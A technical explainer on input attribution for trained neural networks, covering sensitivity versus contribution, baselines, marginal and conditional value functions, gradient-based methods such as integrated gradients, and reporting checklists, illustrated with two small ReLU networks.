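# Input attribution for trained neural networks: methods, tests and limits

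## What input attribution measures

Input attribution is a family of methods for explaining the outputs of trained neural networks. Given a network, an input and one output of interest, a method gives each part of the input, called a feature, a numerical score for how much it mattered to that output. Features are usually pixels in a photograph, words in a sentence, individual bases in a stretch of DNA, and quantities such as age or heart rate in a medical record. For an image, people usually draw the scores over the picture as a heat map, or saliency map, often with red for features that raise the output and blue for features that lower it.

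*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives several reasons for computing attribution scores. A developer can use them to debug the network. A doctor can see which part of a scan led to the network's recommendation and judge how far to trust the recommendation. An analyst can look for patterns the network learned in training and write them into a rule-based system.

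*Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on the subject, notes that the literature uses attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms. But sensitivity and contribution are different quantities, and much of the confusion over heat maps comes from treating them as the same.

### Two small networks

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The standard way to train one, described in *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024), is to collect examples with known answers, pick a loss function that measures how far the predictions fall from those answers, and adjust the parameters to make the loss small. After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the network uses the same rule to turn each new set of input numbers into output numbers.

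The network consists of units in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming values by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through an activation function f, a fixed nonlinear curve. That is, it computes z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b and then f(z). The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A very common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The last layer produces one or more outputs. An image classifier with 1,000 classes has 1,000 outputs, one score per class, and an attribution concerns one output at a time.

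Two networks with two inputs each are enough to show most of the difficulties:

- Network A: f(x1, x2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)
- Network B: f(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

Network A comes from a figure in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017). It has a single hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output), with weights −1 and −1 and bias 1. Network B has two hidden units and subtracts one unit's output from the other's. When neither input is negative, both networks compute min(1, x1 + x2). The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1.

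Take the input (1, 0.5). In network A the hidden unit receives 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5, ReLU turns that into 0, and the output is 1 − 0 = 1. In network B the hidden units hold 1.5 and 0.5, and the output is 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The networks agree here, as they do at every other non-negative input. (They part ways below zero: at (−1, 0) network A gives −1 and network B gives 0.)

This sort of coincidence can arise in real networks too. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that when an architecture has more degrees of freedom than it needs to represent a function, two different sets of parameter values may give that function, and training can reach either, depending on the initial values.

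The gradient of an output with respect to the inputs is a list of slopes, one per feature. The slope for x1 is the rate at which the output changes when x1 changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. Attribution holds the parameters fixed, unlike training, which uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. At (0.3, 0.2) both small networks output 0.5 and have gradient (1, 1), so raising x1 by 0.01 raises the output by 0.01. At (1, 0.5) the inputs sum to more than 1 and both gradients are (0, 0), because network A's hidden unit is on the flat part of its ReLU and network B's two hidden units rise at the same rate and cancel each other out. The usual word for this condition is saturation.

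### Sensitivity and contribution

So at (1, 0.5) a heat map of the gradient would be blank. Yet the two inputs together account for the entire output, which is 1 here and would be 0 if both inputs were zero.

The gradient measures sensitivity, the effect of a small change. Contribution is each feature's share of the output, and in this example the contributions should add up to 1. Contributions have to be measured from a starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues include this starting point in their formal definition, in which an attribution is a list of numbers (a1, …, an) computed for an input x *relative to a baseline input* x′, with ai the contribution of feature i. In the example the baseline is (0, 0).

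Sensitivity and contribution can rank features in opposite orders, even in a linear model. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) illustrates this with a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The sensitivities, which are useful for deciding where to put the next dollar, are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more in the second investment. But suppose the person put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, and the contributions explain where it came from: $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second.

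Sensitivity is sometimes the right thing to compute. In April 1991 Klimasauskas, in *Neural Nets Tell Why*, worked through a hypothetical network that scores credit applications and turns down anything below 0.5. One applicant scores 0.3. Raising the applicant's income by 10% lifts the score to 0.60, cutting expenses by 10% lifts it to 0.40, and changing "rents" to "owns" lifts it to 0.31. These results are useful to an applicant who wants to know what would change the decision. Klimasauskas also noted that an input may be important even if small changes to it have no effect, because they might have one when the other inputs take other values. The suggested remedy was to enlarge the change until the output moved. Ancona and colleagues give a more modern use for sensitivities, the design of adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make the network's output badly wrong.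 For explanation, though, they think people usually want contribution, and that seems right, since people read heat maps as showing what the output came from.

Outside linear models, the function doesn't determine how much each input contributes to the output. In the investment model, each term belongs to one investment, so there is an obvious way to split the total. The small networks output 1 at (1, 0.5), but there is no obvious way to divide that 1 between the inputs. Setting x2 to zero changes nothing, setting x1 to zero lowers the output to 0.5, and setting both to zero lowers it to 0. Splitting the 1 in proportion to the inputs gives 2/3 and 1/3. Adding the inputs one at a time, in each of the two possible orders, and averaging the increases gives 3/4 and 1/4. Both splits add up to 1 and come from well-known methods, and nothing about the network makes either one the correct split.

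### One input or many

The scores described so far are local, meaning that they concern a single input. Global scores are meant to describe the network across a whole population of inputs. For a linear model, the distinction hardly matters for sensitivity, since each coefficient is the slope everywhere. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) explains that image work is mostly local because, with complex networks and inputs, it is hard to claim that a given pixel always makes a similar contribution. For example, a dog's face can appear anywhere in an image.

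A global score can be computed by averaging local scores, but the average depends on the data as well as the network. Suppose the inputs to network A are spread evenly over the square where x1 and x2 run from 0 to 1. The slope for x1 is 1 in the half of the square where x1 + x2 is below 1, and 0 in the other half, so the average sensitivity is 0.5, although no input has that slope. If the inputs to the same network are instead spread evenly over the square from 0 to 2, the region with slope 1 covers only an eighth of the area, and the average falls to 0.125. Signed scores can also cancel when averaged, so a feature that raises the output for half the population and lowers it for the other half can get a global score of zero. Averaging absolute values avoids this but loses the direction of the effect.

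In the literature, "local" usually refers to one input and "global" to many. Ancona and colleagues instead use "local" for sensitivity and "global" for contribution, both computed at one input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) adopts their usage and notes that other authors use the terms differently.

### Three questions behind one heat map

Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye complication of diabetes, from photographs of the retina. The scores were concentrated on a few spots that seem to be lesions. Such a map shows what the network responds to, but it is easily misread as also showing what is true of the disease and how the network works inside.

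Attribution most directly measures what a network responds to. For example, one network sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. Attribution scores showed that the phrase "total number" counted towards a numeric answer and the name "charles" counted towards yes or no. Both are equally valid findings about the network. But the first is a sensible rule about English and the second is an accident of the training data, and only someone who already knows English can tell which is which.

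The scores alone can't supply that knowledge in a domain where nobody has it yet, though it is tempting to use them that way. Wright and colleagues warn their fellow epidemiologists that methods built for prediction don't by themselves help in understanding diseases or identifying risk factors. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make the corresponding point about attribution scores in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Most attribution methods compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state. Changing x1 in the network's input is different from changing the thing in the world that x1 records.

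Networks A and B show the limit of input attribution for explaining how a network works inside. For positive inputs, they have the same outputs and slopes (except at the corner where x1 + x2 = 1, where neither has a slope). At (1, 0.5), one of them has a single hidden unit that is off, and the other has two that are on and cancel each other. Any score that depends only on the function must be the same for both, so it can't show which mechanism a network uses. Someone asking what the network responds to should want equal scores for A and B, but studying the mechanism requires a tool that distinguishes them.

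Attribution scores can still hint at how a network works internally. Sundararajan and colleagues ran their method on a chemistry network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given target, and found that several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. This looked wrong, so they examined the architecture and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, which explained the identical scores. They say that they have not addressed the logic the network employs or the interactions between features.

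A map may also be wrong about the network. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* tries three methods on a photograph of a dog sitting with a book, which a standard image classifier labels "greyhound" with 35% probability. One of the methods, Grad-CAM, highlights only the area of the book. The network may have relied on the book, or the method may have failed. We can't check which, because nobody has a list of the pixels the network relied on.

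### From connection weights to heat maps

The first measures of this kind were for small networks with a handful of meaningful inputs. *Interpreting neural network connection weights* (G. D. Garson, 1991) proposed a way to rank a network's inputs by relative importance. According to the guide to NeuralNetTools, an R package on CRAN, the method traces every path from an input through the hidden layer to the output, tallies the absolute values of the weights along those paths, and scales the result against the other inputs. The scores are global, meaning they are computed from the weights alone, without reference to particular input values. They don't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

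Ecologists adopted Garson's algorithm because they had networks that predicted well but also needed to explain nature. As a typical example, *Predicting the structure and diversity of young-of-the-year fish assemblages in large rivers* describes networks trained on 596 samples to predict the abundance and diversity of young fish from their microhabitat. Correlations between predicted and observed values were 0.70 to 0.85, and Garson's algorithm was then used to explain the predictions. In 2002 Olden and Jackson added a randomisation test to check whether an input's importance was greater than expected by chance.

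Nobody could measure the accuracy of the rankings on field data, because the true importance of each variable was unknown. *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* (Olden, Joy and Death, 2004) therefore used simulated data with known relationships. Garson's algorithm, the most used in ecology, did worst. The best method multiplies the signed weights along each route and sums the products. Its rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones, against 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. But it has trouble with the two small networks, giving each input a score of 1 in network A and 0 in network B. Garson's algorithm was still in use in October 2025, when *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* used it to rank the inputs of a neural network.

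After the network AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet object-recognition contest by a wide margin, researchers had models that were worth explaining but much harder to explain than earlier ones. Bau (2024) explains in *Salience Maps* that the computations are long and hard to follow, and that the inputs are pixels, which mean little individually. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted a diagnostic that would show why such networks worked and how to improve them. In one technique, they slid a small grey square across the picture and recorded how far the class score fell at each position. The score for "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. The technique is easy to understand but slow, because each picture takes hundreds of runs of the network.

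A month later, in December 2013, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, obtained a map from a single backward pass. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any given image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they took the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, dropped the signs, and kept the largest value across the colour channels. (They credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique in 2010.)

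"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used its saliency maps to locate objects. The network had learned from 1.2 million images with class labels but no object locations, and the maps still located objects well enough to enter the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. The entry had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train on locations. Sensitivity is reasonable to compute for this task, since the map only has to show where the object is.

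Many of the methods published between 2015 and 2017 had a more demanding aim, to account properly for the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (Bach and colleagues, 2015) redistributes the output score backward through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels. LIME (Ribeiro and colleagues, 2016) fits a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, to help people decide whether to trust a prediction. *Not Just a Black Box* introduced DeepLIFT in May 2016 and objected that gradients mislead wherever the local slope is zero. DeepLIFT's developers tested the fuller 2017 version on handwritten digits and simulated DNA sequences, and network A is their example of the problem with gradients. Sundararajan and colleagues published integrated gradients in March 2017, with a proof that its scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. The same year,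 Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

These methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (identical rankings would give 1). Sarpong and Commey trace many of the disagreements to choices built into each method that users seldom see, such as what it means for a feature to be absent and which reference input to compare against. In their view, every attribution method relies on such assumptions, and a heat map means little until its author states them.

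## Setting the question, the features and the baseline

Before computing scores, someone has to decide which output number to explain, what counts as a feature, what to compare the input with, and how to define the network's output when only some features are present. Software usually has defaults for all of these, so it's easy to make the choices without noticing.

### Which number to explain

The softmax function turns a classifier's class scores, also called logits, into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. An attribution can explain a class score, a probability, or the difference between two class scores, and the choice can lead to very different attributions.

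Suppose a classifier chooses between greyhound, whippet and armchair, and gives a photograph scores of 5, 4 and 0. The probability of greyhound is 0.73. Painting out the dog's long legs lowers both dog scores by 2, which leaves scores of 3, 2 and 0 and a greyhound probability of 0.71. So the legs add 2 points to the greyhound score, about 0.02 to the greyhound probability, and nothing to the difference between the greyhound and whippet scores.

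The class score is the usual quantity to explain, and Sarpong and Commey use it for classifiers. However, adding the same amount to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so part of a map of one score may have no bearing on the decision. People act on probabilities, but these barely change near 1, even when the scores change a lot. If one class leads its only rival by 10 points, its probability is 0.99995, and losing a feature worth 3 points only lowers that to 0.9991. The difference between two class scores equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and is suited to explaining why the network chose one class over another. The difference is probably a better choice when maps for rival classes look almost the same, and the score is probably better when the map for a very confident prediction is faint.

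The choice of which class to explain also matters, especially when the network is wrong. In tests on 1,000 photographs, Murphy and Shrestha explained the true class if the network gave it a probability above 0.05, and the network's top class otherwise (*Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, 2026). The rule is sensible, but some of the resulting maps show evidence for the right answer and others show what led to a mistake.

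Language models add a further difficulty because they produce text rather than one number. Sarpong and Commey list possible targets for attribution: the score of a single token (a word or piece of a word), the probability of a whole sequence, and the correctness of the answer. They consider attribution for these models largely an open problem.

### What counts as a feature

An image network takes pixels as input, but people looking at a heat map want to know about parts of objects, such as ears and paws. A DNA network takes single bases, but much of the biology lies in motifs, which are short patterns of bases that proteins bind to. Using small features shows fine detail and doesn't require deciding in advance where one object ends and the next begins. Larger features, such as image regions or sentences, are easier to read and take less computation to test, but their scores don't show which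 parts inside them mattered.

The size of the features also affects the attributions. In the running example of two small networks at the input (1, 0.5), zeroing the inputs one at a time accounts for only half of the output, while zeroing both together as a single feature accounts for all of it. Similarly, if a DNA sequence has two copies of a motif and either is enough for a high output, removing only one copy has no effect. When removing features one at a time gives a nearly blank map for a high output, the features are probably too small.

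Methods whose scores add up to the output have a related problem, because the scores depend on how the input is divided into features. Suppose a text network outputs 1 if "total", "number" and "of" are all present, and 0 otherwise. Adding the words in every possible order and averaging how much each one increases the output gives each word 1/3. If "total number" counts as one feature, the same procedure gives it 1/2, although its two words total 2/3 when scored separately. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn against comparing scores across pixels, regions, tokens and words unless the author states how one set of features maps onto the other.

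They also want authors to report how the scores are processed before being displayed. For example, to combine the scores for a pixel's three colour channels, Simonyan and colleagues kept only the largest absolute value, whereas Murphy and Shrestha add up the signed scores. A pixel with scores of +3, −3 and 0 is bright on the first kind of map and blank on the second.

### What to compare the input with

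Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that requiring completeness without a baseline leads to a contradiction. For example, if a network outputs 5 for every input, none of its features matters, so every score should be 0, but completeness would require the scores to add up to 5. With a baseline, the scores only have to add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, which is 0.

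In the running example, the output at the baseline (0, 0) is 0, so there is 1 unit of output to share between the inputs. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the output is already 1, so there is nothing to share. With (0, 0.5), there is half a unit to share, and x1 gets all of it because x2 has the same value in the baseline and the input. All three results correctly describe the same network at the same input.

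Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Attribution Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the baseline value as representing the masked state of a feature. But most features have no natural value that means "absent". For example, a blood pressure of zero indicates a dead patient rather than a missing reading, and a black pixel is an ordinary pixel.

| Baseline | In its favour | How it goes wrong |
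|---|---|---|
| Zero (a black image) | Simple, and natural where zero means "none" | Black parts of an object get no credit, however much they matter |
| Average of the data | Shows what is unusual about this input | Average values get no credit; the average photograph is plain grey |
| Blurred copy of the image | Keeps the rough colours and layout | Large smooth areas hardly change, so they get little credit |
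| Shuffled copy of a sequence | Keeps the mix of letters but breaks up patterns | Can create new patterns by chance, so one shuffle isn't enough |
| Sample of real inputs | Doesn't depend on one arbitrary point | Needs many runs, and the answer depends on who is in the sample |

An average baseline can give different scores to two inputs that have the same value and that the function treats identically. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, discuss the function x1 + x2, where each input is either 1 or 2. Suppose x1 equals 2 in 90% of cases and x2 equals 2 in 10%. At the input (2, 2), x1 gets a score of 0.1 and x2 gets 0.9. Sundararajan and Najmi had counted this as a failure of symmetry, but Janzing and colleagues think it is reasonable because the rarer value does more to explain why the output is above average. That seems right, provided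 the reader knows that the scores explain the output's difference from the average.

The choice of baseline can reverse conclusions as well as rescale them. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee in which switching from a zero to an average baseline could change the sign of the scores for most features. They argue that this is a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones. Researchers can test their findings by repeating the attribution with a second plausible baseline to see which ones hold. It also helps to check the network's output on the baseline itself. If a black baseline image already gets a high class score, the attribution map will leave out whatever produced that score.

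A single baseline point can also affect scores through the region around it. Murphy and Shrestha show this for integrated gradients, which adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. They took a function of two inputs with one bump, moved the bump around a circle centred on the origin, and recorded the scores at (1, 1). The scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line, even though it never came near (1, 1). Their alternative method starts from a broad distribution of inputs and gradually narrows it around the actual input. This weakened the effect but did not remove it.

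### When only some features are present

Many methods need the network's output when only a subset S of the features is present. A network can't run with missing inputs, so a rule called the value function has to fill the gap. Write x for the actual input, X for a random input from the data, R for the features outside S, and E for an average. The two main rules are:

- Marginal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
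- Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The marginal rule keeps the present features at their actual values and fills in the others from randomly chosen records. If a single baseline x′ replaces those records, the rule gives f(x_S, x′_R). The conditional rule fills in the others only from cases that match the actual input on the present features. With no features present, both rules give the average output, and with all of them present, both give f(x). The total to divide among the features is therefore the same under both rules, though each feature's share can differ.

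The rules agree when the features are independent. When features are correlated, as *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) explains, fixing one of them changes the distribution of the others, and the change carries through to the scores. Suppose that half the records in the running example are (0, 0) and half are (1, 0.5), so that x2 is always half of x1. For the input (1, 0.5), the values are:

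| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.75 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The rows differ only where x2 alone is present. The marginal rule averages the outputs at (0, 0.5) and (1, 0.5), which are 0.5 and 1, to get 0.75. Under the conditional rule, x2 = 0.5 implies x1 = 1, so the output is 1. Each feature's Shapley value is the average increase in output from adding it, taken over both orders. The marginal rule gives 0.375 for x1 and 0.125 for x2, and the conditional rule gives 0.25 for each.

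### True to the model or true to the data

The dispute over these rules began with SHAP. Lundberg and Lee's theory used the conditional rule, but it was hard to compute, so their software assumed independent features and used the marginal rule as an approximation. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that they should stop, because the theory should have used the marginal rule too.

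Janzing and colleagues' main example is a function that ignores one of its inputs, f(x1, x2) = x1, on data where x2 always equals x1 and the values 0 and 1 are equally common. At (1, 1) the output is 0.5 above average. The marginal rule assigns all of that to x1. The conditional rule assigns 0.25 to each input because either one reveals the other, so it credits a feature that the function never uses. Janzing and colleagues attribute this mistake to confusing the features of a real object with the numbers fed into the algorithm. Even if x1 and x2 are inseparable in the world, anyone can change one number in the input and leave the other alone, and the marginal rule measures the effect of doing that.

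They also compared the rules on linear models and found the marginal scores much closer to the known contributions. This experiment adds little to the argument, since they calculated a known contribution as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what the marginal rule gives for a linear model.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that neither rule is right in general. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from four measurements of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The conditional rule still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with measurements the model uses. This misrepresents what the model computes, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a lender has dropped a sensitive attribute and kept close substitutes for it.

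Chen and colleagues then compared the rules on two tasks. For loans, they ranked the features behind each applicant's predicted risk of default and replaced up to ten of the top features with their averages, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This test also favours the marginal rule by design, since it changes some numbers and holds the rest fixed. If a real applicant's income rose, other entries would probably change too. For biology, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the others. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it spread credit across each group.

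However, they got similar results by applying the marginal rule to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated features. Fitting it took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours. So even for a scientist who cares about the data, changing the model may be better than changing the value function.

For explaining a particular network, the marginal rule is the better default, because a feature the network doesn't use should get no credit. Marginal scores still don't directly describe the world, because a network may use a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target and only cancels noise in another feature. These scores are commonly called "interventional", which encourages confusion on this point. As *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) explains, the intervention is on the algorithm's inputs and ignores causal relationships between the real features.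 That paper proposes a third rule that includes these relationships, but the user must already know something about them.

### Inputs unlike any in training

The marginal rule has a serious drawback because it can require the network's outputs for inputs that never occur in the data, and training does little to constrain those outputs. In the running example, these inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). With real records, the same mixing can pair a toddler's age with a mortgage.

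The functions min(1, x1 + x2), x1 and 2·x2 all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 0.5), so no record in the data distinguishes them. The conditional scores are (0.25, 0.25) for all three, while the marginal scores are (0.375, 0.125), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5), respectively. The marginal scores correctly distinguish the functions, but only by using inputs that never occur. If training could equally well have produced any of the three, the marginal scores depend partly on which one it happened to produce.

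Someone can also exploit this weakness. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial records that SHAP and LIME create, so the explanations did not reveal the discrimination.

Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional rule for risk management because it avoids impossible records. The rule is hard to estimate because even a large dataset may contain no other record that matches the input on a handful of features. Researchers have estimated it with normal distributions, weighted averages of similar records and generative models, and *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) proposes another estimator. Every such estimate adds a second model, which can have errors that can't be detected from the scores.

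Using a sample of baselines doesn't solve the problem by itself. For tabular data, Murphy and Shrestha draw each feature separately from real values, which can still produce impossible combinations. For images, they start from random noise. Ordinary marginal sampling takes all the absent features from the same record, so those features fit each other, but they may not fit the features that are present.

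A simple remedy is to treat strongly correlated features as one. If x1 and x2 form a single feature in the running example, replacing it gives either (0, 0) or (1, 0.5), both of which are real records, and the pair gets a score of 0.5 under either rule. This score doesn't show how much each input contributed, but nobody could have learned that from real cases in this dataset. Inspecting a few dozen filled-in inputs before trusting any scores is also quick, and impossible ones are often obvious.

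### Reporting the choices

In July 2026 Sarpong and Commey organised these decisions into five specification choices, each of which applies to some methods and not others:

- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference, meaning the baseline or set of baselines;
- the path from the baseline to the input, for methods that follow one;
- the perturbation distribution, which determines which altered inputs a method tries;
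- the conservation rule, for methods that pass a quantity back through the network's layers and have to preserve its total.

They also propose a checklist of ten items for any study that reports attribution scores:

1. The model, its training data and the output number explained.
2. The features, any grouping, and any processing of the scores for display.
3. The baseline or baseline distribution.
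4. The value function or perturbation distribution.
5. The path, or the way the method samples subsets of features.
6. The mathematical properties that the method has and lacks, such as completeness.
7. The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the remaining uncertainty.
8. Whether the scores change when someone randomises the network's weights or its training labels.
9. One measure of faithfulness and one of stability.
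10. The known failures that could apply.

An attribution report can be short. One sample report, for integrated gradients on an image classifier, lists the output as the class score before softmax, the features as individual pixels, the baseline as an image with a 30-pixel blur, and the path as a straight line in 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. Another, for a credit model with 14 features, includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

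Sarpong and Commey treat items 1 and 2 as essential for every family of methods. They add items 3 and 5 for methods that follow a path, and stress item 4 for Shapley values. Items 1 to 4 should generally come first, because without them a reader can't tell what a score means. Items 8 and 9 come next, because they help the reader judge whether to believe the score. Item 6 is less urgent, because a reader can usually look it up from the method's name.

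Researchers can complete the checklist by stating their choices without justifying them. For the running example, someone could fill in all ten items with (1, 0) as the baseline and still have nothing to explain. Better choices may not help the people who use the scores. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values, including zero, average, marginal and conditional ones. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. No version made their decisions more accurate, but the explanations made them more confident. The models were logistic regressions and decision-tree ensembles, so the result may not apply to image networks, where people read the scores differently.

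The checklist is also written for researchers and could be of little use to a loan applicant. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) argue that whoever provides an explanation should say in ordinary language what the recipient may conclude from it. One of their sample cards has advice for a rejected applicant to build up savings of 100 Deutschmarks, with the caveat that this holds only as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account.

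## Computing scores from gradients and by propagation

Software for training neural networks can compute the slope of an output with respect to every input feature in one backward pass. The pass starts at the output and works back through the layers using the chain rule. It takes about as much computation as running the network once or twice more, regardless of the number of features, whereas covering up pixels one at a time requires a separate run for each. Gradient methods use these slopes, sometimes after averaging them or multiplying them by the input. Propagation methods also use a backward pass, but they divide credit within each layer using rules other than the slope.

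At (1, 0.5), with (0, 0) as the baseline where a method needs one, the two small networks get these scores for x1 and x2:

| Method | Backward passes | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Gradient times input | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | a few dozen | (0.04, 0.04) | (0.04, 0.04) |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |
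| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 1 | (2/3, 1/3) | (2/3, 1/3) |
| LRP, ε-rule | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| LRP, positive-contributions rule | 1 | (0, 0) | (2/3, 1/3) |

### The gradient, and gradient times input

The plain gradient method scores each feature by its slope at the actual input:

- s_i = ∂f/∂x_i

The software runs the network, then sends a signal of 1 back from the chosen output. It multiplies the signal by the weights at each layer and blocks it at every ReLU that was off. Both small networks are saturated at the input (1, 0.5), so every score is 0.

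Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a violation of a basic requirement that a feature should get a non-zero score if the input and the baseline differ only in that feature and give different outputs. They call the requirement "sensitivity", which is confusing because most people use that word for the gradient. Their example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), is network A with a single input, and it saturates in the same way.

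Gradient maps of photographs also tend to be speckled, and neighbouring pixels on the same object can get very different scores. This happens because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, and its gradient can jump when a tiny change in the input turns a unit on or off. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) describes the gradients of deep networks as noisy, unstable and highly sensitive to small changes in the input.

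Gradient times input turns the slope into a rough contribution:

- s_i = x_i · ∂f/∂x_i

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is each feature's contribution measured from zero, as in the investment example. In a network, this method assumes that the slope at the actual input held all the way from zero. It doesn't fix saturation, because a zero slope still gives a score of zero. The score can also jump when the input barely changes. Shrikumar and colleagues give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10. At x = 10, the output and the score are both 0. At x = 10.01, the output is only 0.01, but x gets a score of 10.01 and the bias gets −10.

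Two early attempts at cleaner maps changed how the backward pass treats ReLUs. Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network discards every negative signal. Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues published in 2014, also blocks the signal at units that were inactive in the forward pass. Both methods produce crisp maps, but neither can reliably show evidence against a class. In one small network built by Sundararajan and colleagues, both methods give a score of zero, for every input, to a feature that lowers the output. Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Nie and colleagues that both methods essentially recover the input image and don't reflect how the network made its decision, so a sharp outline of a dog is weak evidence that the network used the outline.

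### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues in 2017, treats the speckle as noise to average away. It makes n copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each one, and averages the gradients:

- s = (1/n) · Σ_k ∇f(x + noise_k)

The average estimates the slope of a blurred version of the function, in which each output is an average over nearby inputs. Each copy requires one forward and one backward pass.

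In network A, the slope is 1 wherever x1 + x2 is below 1 and 0 elsewhere. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 on each input, about 4% of the noisy copies of (1, 0.5) fall where the slope is 1, so each input scores about 0.04. Raising the standard deviation to 0.5 raises each score to 0.24. The scores therefore depend heavily on a setting that has no correct value. They also still measure sensitivity, so the two inputs score the same even though one is twice as large, and the scores don't add up to the output. SmoothGrad is reasonable for cleaning up a gradient map, but not for dividing the output among the inputs.

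### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deals with saturation by collecting slopes all the way from the baseline x′ to the input x, including the stretch before the output levels off:

- IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α is the fraction of a straight line travelled so far. The integral is the average slope for feature i along that line, and the method multiplies it by the change in the feature along the line.

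In the running example, the point at fraction α is (α, 0.5α), and its coordinates add up to 1.5α. Both slopes are 1 until that sum reaches 1, at α = 2/3, and 0 afterwards, so the average slope is 2/3 for each input. Multiplying this average by the distances of 1 and 0.5 gives scores of 2/3 and 1/3, which add up to the output of 1.

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at fraction α, so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) is the output at the input. The chain rule gives the rate at which g changes:

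- g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′))

By the theorem, integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives IG_1 + IG_2 + … + IG_n, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

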